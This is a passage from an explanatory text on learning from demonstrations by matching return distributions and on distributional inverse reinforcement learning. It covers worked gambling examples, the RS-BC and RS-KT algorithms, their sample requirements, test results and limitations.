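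### Copying the return distribution

A program that imitates a person's choices may not need a utility function. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposed training such a program to produce the same return distribution as the person. If it succeeds, it has the same expected utility as the person under every utility function, including the person's own.

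They measure the difference between two distributions with the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average gap between their outcomes when both are lined up from worst to best. In the two-stage game, the four equally likely outcomes are €50, €50, €150 and €150 for safe–safe, and €50, €50, €100 and €220 for safe–risky. The gaps are €0, €0, €50 and €70, so the distance is €30.

If the distance is at most ε, the averages differ by at most ε, CVaR at level α by at most ε/α, and expected utility by at most ε times the steepest slope of U. Under stricter measures, €100 and €101 count as entirely different outcomes, which can make learning impractical. Lazzati and Metelli constructed a problem with 11 states and seven steps in which 999,999 observed plays are too few to guarantee a close match by such a measure.

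An imitator must take past earnings into account. If a player follows safe–risky, every Markovian policy in the two-stage game, randomised or not, is exactly €30 away. Lazzati and Metelli proved that a policy based only on the current state, the time step and the running total can reproduce anyone's return distribution exactly, even if the person responds to other details of the past. This includes people whose choices fit no utility function. The imitator then reproduces their mistakes, including dominated choices.

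Their two programs both require known rewards and round totals to a grid:

- RS-BC counts how often the person took each action at each combination of state, time step and running total, and acts with the same frequencies. It does not need to know the chances in the problem.
- RS-KT records only the person's totals. It then uses the known chances to find the policy whose return distribution is closest to the recorded one.

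With S states, A actions and H steps that each give a reward between 0 and 1, RS-KT needs about H²/ε² plays to come within ε. The number of plays doesn't depend on S or A, because the program only has to estimate the distribution of one number. The guarantee for RS-BC requires about SAH⁶/ε³ plays.

In a small problem, however, RS-KT can treat luck as a preference, as TRACTOR-UL can. Suppose again that the coin pays €100 in 60 of the always-safe player's 100 plays. If the imitator always takes the €50, its distribution is €10 away from the recorded one, because its tosses won't be as lucky on average. If it gambles 40% of the time after a bad toss, the distance falls to €8, since some of its wins make up for the missing lucky tosses. RS-KT therefore gambles, although the player never did. RS-BC copies the safe choice every time and matches the player's true distribution exactly.

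Lazzati and Metelli tested both programs on random problems with simulated experts. The table shows the average distance from the expert in problems with two states, two actions and five steps, where totals range from 0 to 5. The last column gives the results for ordinary copying, which ignores past earnings.

| Plays observed | RS-BC | RS-KT | Ordinary copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.081 | 0.095 | 0.099 |
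| 300 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.068 |

More data barely improved ordinary copying after the first few hundred plays, because its policies can't respond to earnings. When the expert also ignored past earnings, ordinary copying was the best method. In problems with 300 states, RS-BC's distance hardly improved, from 0.169 after 20 plays to 0.166 after 10,000. The recorded distribution that RS-KT uses was within 0.024 of the true one after 1,000 plays. Lazzati and Metelli did not run the full RS-KT program on these larger problems, but its error can be at most twice that of the recorded distribution, apart from rounding. None of the tests used data from people.

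The method's main weakness is that a return distribution is specific to one problem, so copying it avoids the choice between utility functions only while the problem stays the same. Suppose the prize for the gamble in the two-stage game rises from €120 to €200. Players with utility ln(1 + x) and players with utility 1 − exp(−x/100) both used to take the €50 every time. The first should now gamble after winning €100, and the second should now always gamble. An imitator who aims for the old distribution still never gambles. If the new game also offered a free €10, this imitator would turn it down, because accepting would move every outcome €10 further from the target.

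### Learning the rewards as well

So far, we have known the reward for each action. With an animal or a person whose goals are unclear, we may have to infer the rewards too. Lazzati and Metelli proved that, if the probabilities are known, about SAH³/ε² plays are enough to match a person's return distribution under every possible reward function at once. But they do not have a practical program for doing this.

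In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) do infer the rewards, and they allow the same action to give a different reward each time. Their program alternates between searching for a good policy under its current estimate of the rewards and adjusting that estimate so that the person's return distribution comes closer to dominating the policy's. To measure how far dominance fails, it lines up the outcomes as before but counts only the gaps where the policy does better than the person.

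Wu and colleagues fix the attitude to risk in advance by choosing a risk measure, usually CVaR at 5%, and learn the rewards, whereas utility learning fixes the rewards and learns the attitude to risk. If the assumed attitude is wrong, the estimated rewards can be wrong too. Suppose a player in the two-stage game follows safe–risky, and the program starts with the correct estimate of the payments. Ignoring the randomness that the method adds to its policy, a program that applies CVaR at 5% to each choice takes the €50 every time. In a quarter of cases it does €50 better than the player, so dominance fails by €12.50 on average. The program then changes its estimate of the payments, even though it was correct.

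In one test, a simulated cautious agent moved around a grid with two goals, one of which gave an unpredictable reward. The agent chose the reliable goal in nine out of ten demonstrations. The program detected both goals and the variation in reward at one of them, while a standard Bayesian method did not detect the variation. In another test, the program estimated the rewards of mice from their movements alone, and its average estimates had a correlation of about 0.3 with measured dopamine levels. On three simulated robots with occasional penalties for risky movements, its policies scored about as well as the experts. The robot tests used the same tasks as the demonstrations, so they don't show whether the learned rewards would carry over to new tasks.

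Wu and colleagues do not claim that the rewards their method finds are the only possible ones. The agent on the grid might avoid the unpredictable goal because it dislikes risk, or because it finds that goal less rewarding on average. A program built to assume caution will favour the first explanation, and one built to assume indifference to risk has to favour the second. A different problem could tell these explanations apart. If the unpredictable goal always gave its average reward and we moved it a little closer, an agent that had avoided it only because of the risk would have more reason to go there. Making the reward predictable would not matter to an agent indifferent to risk.
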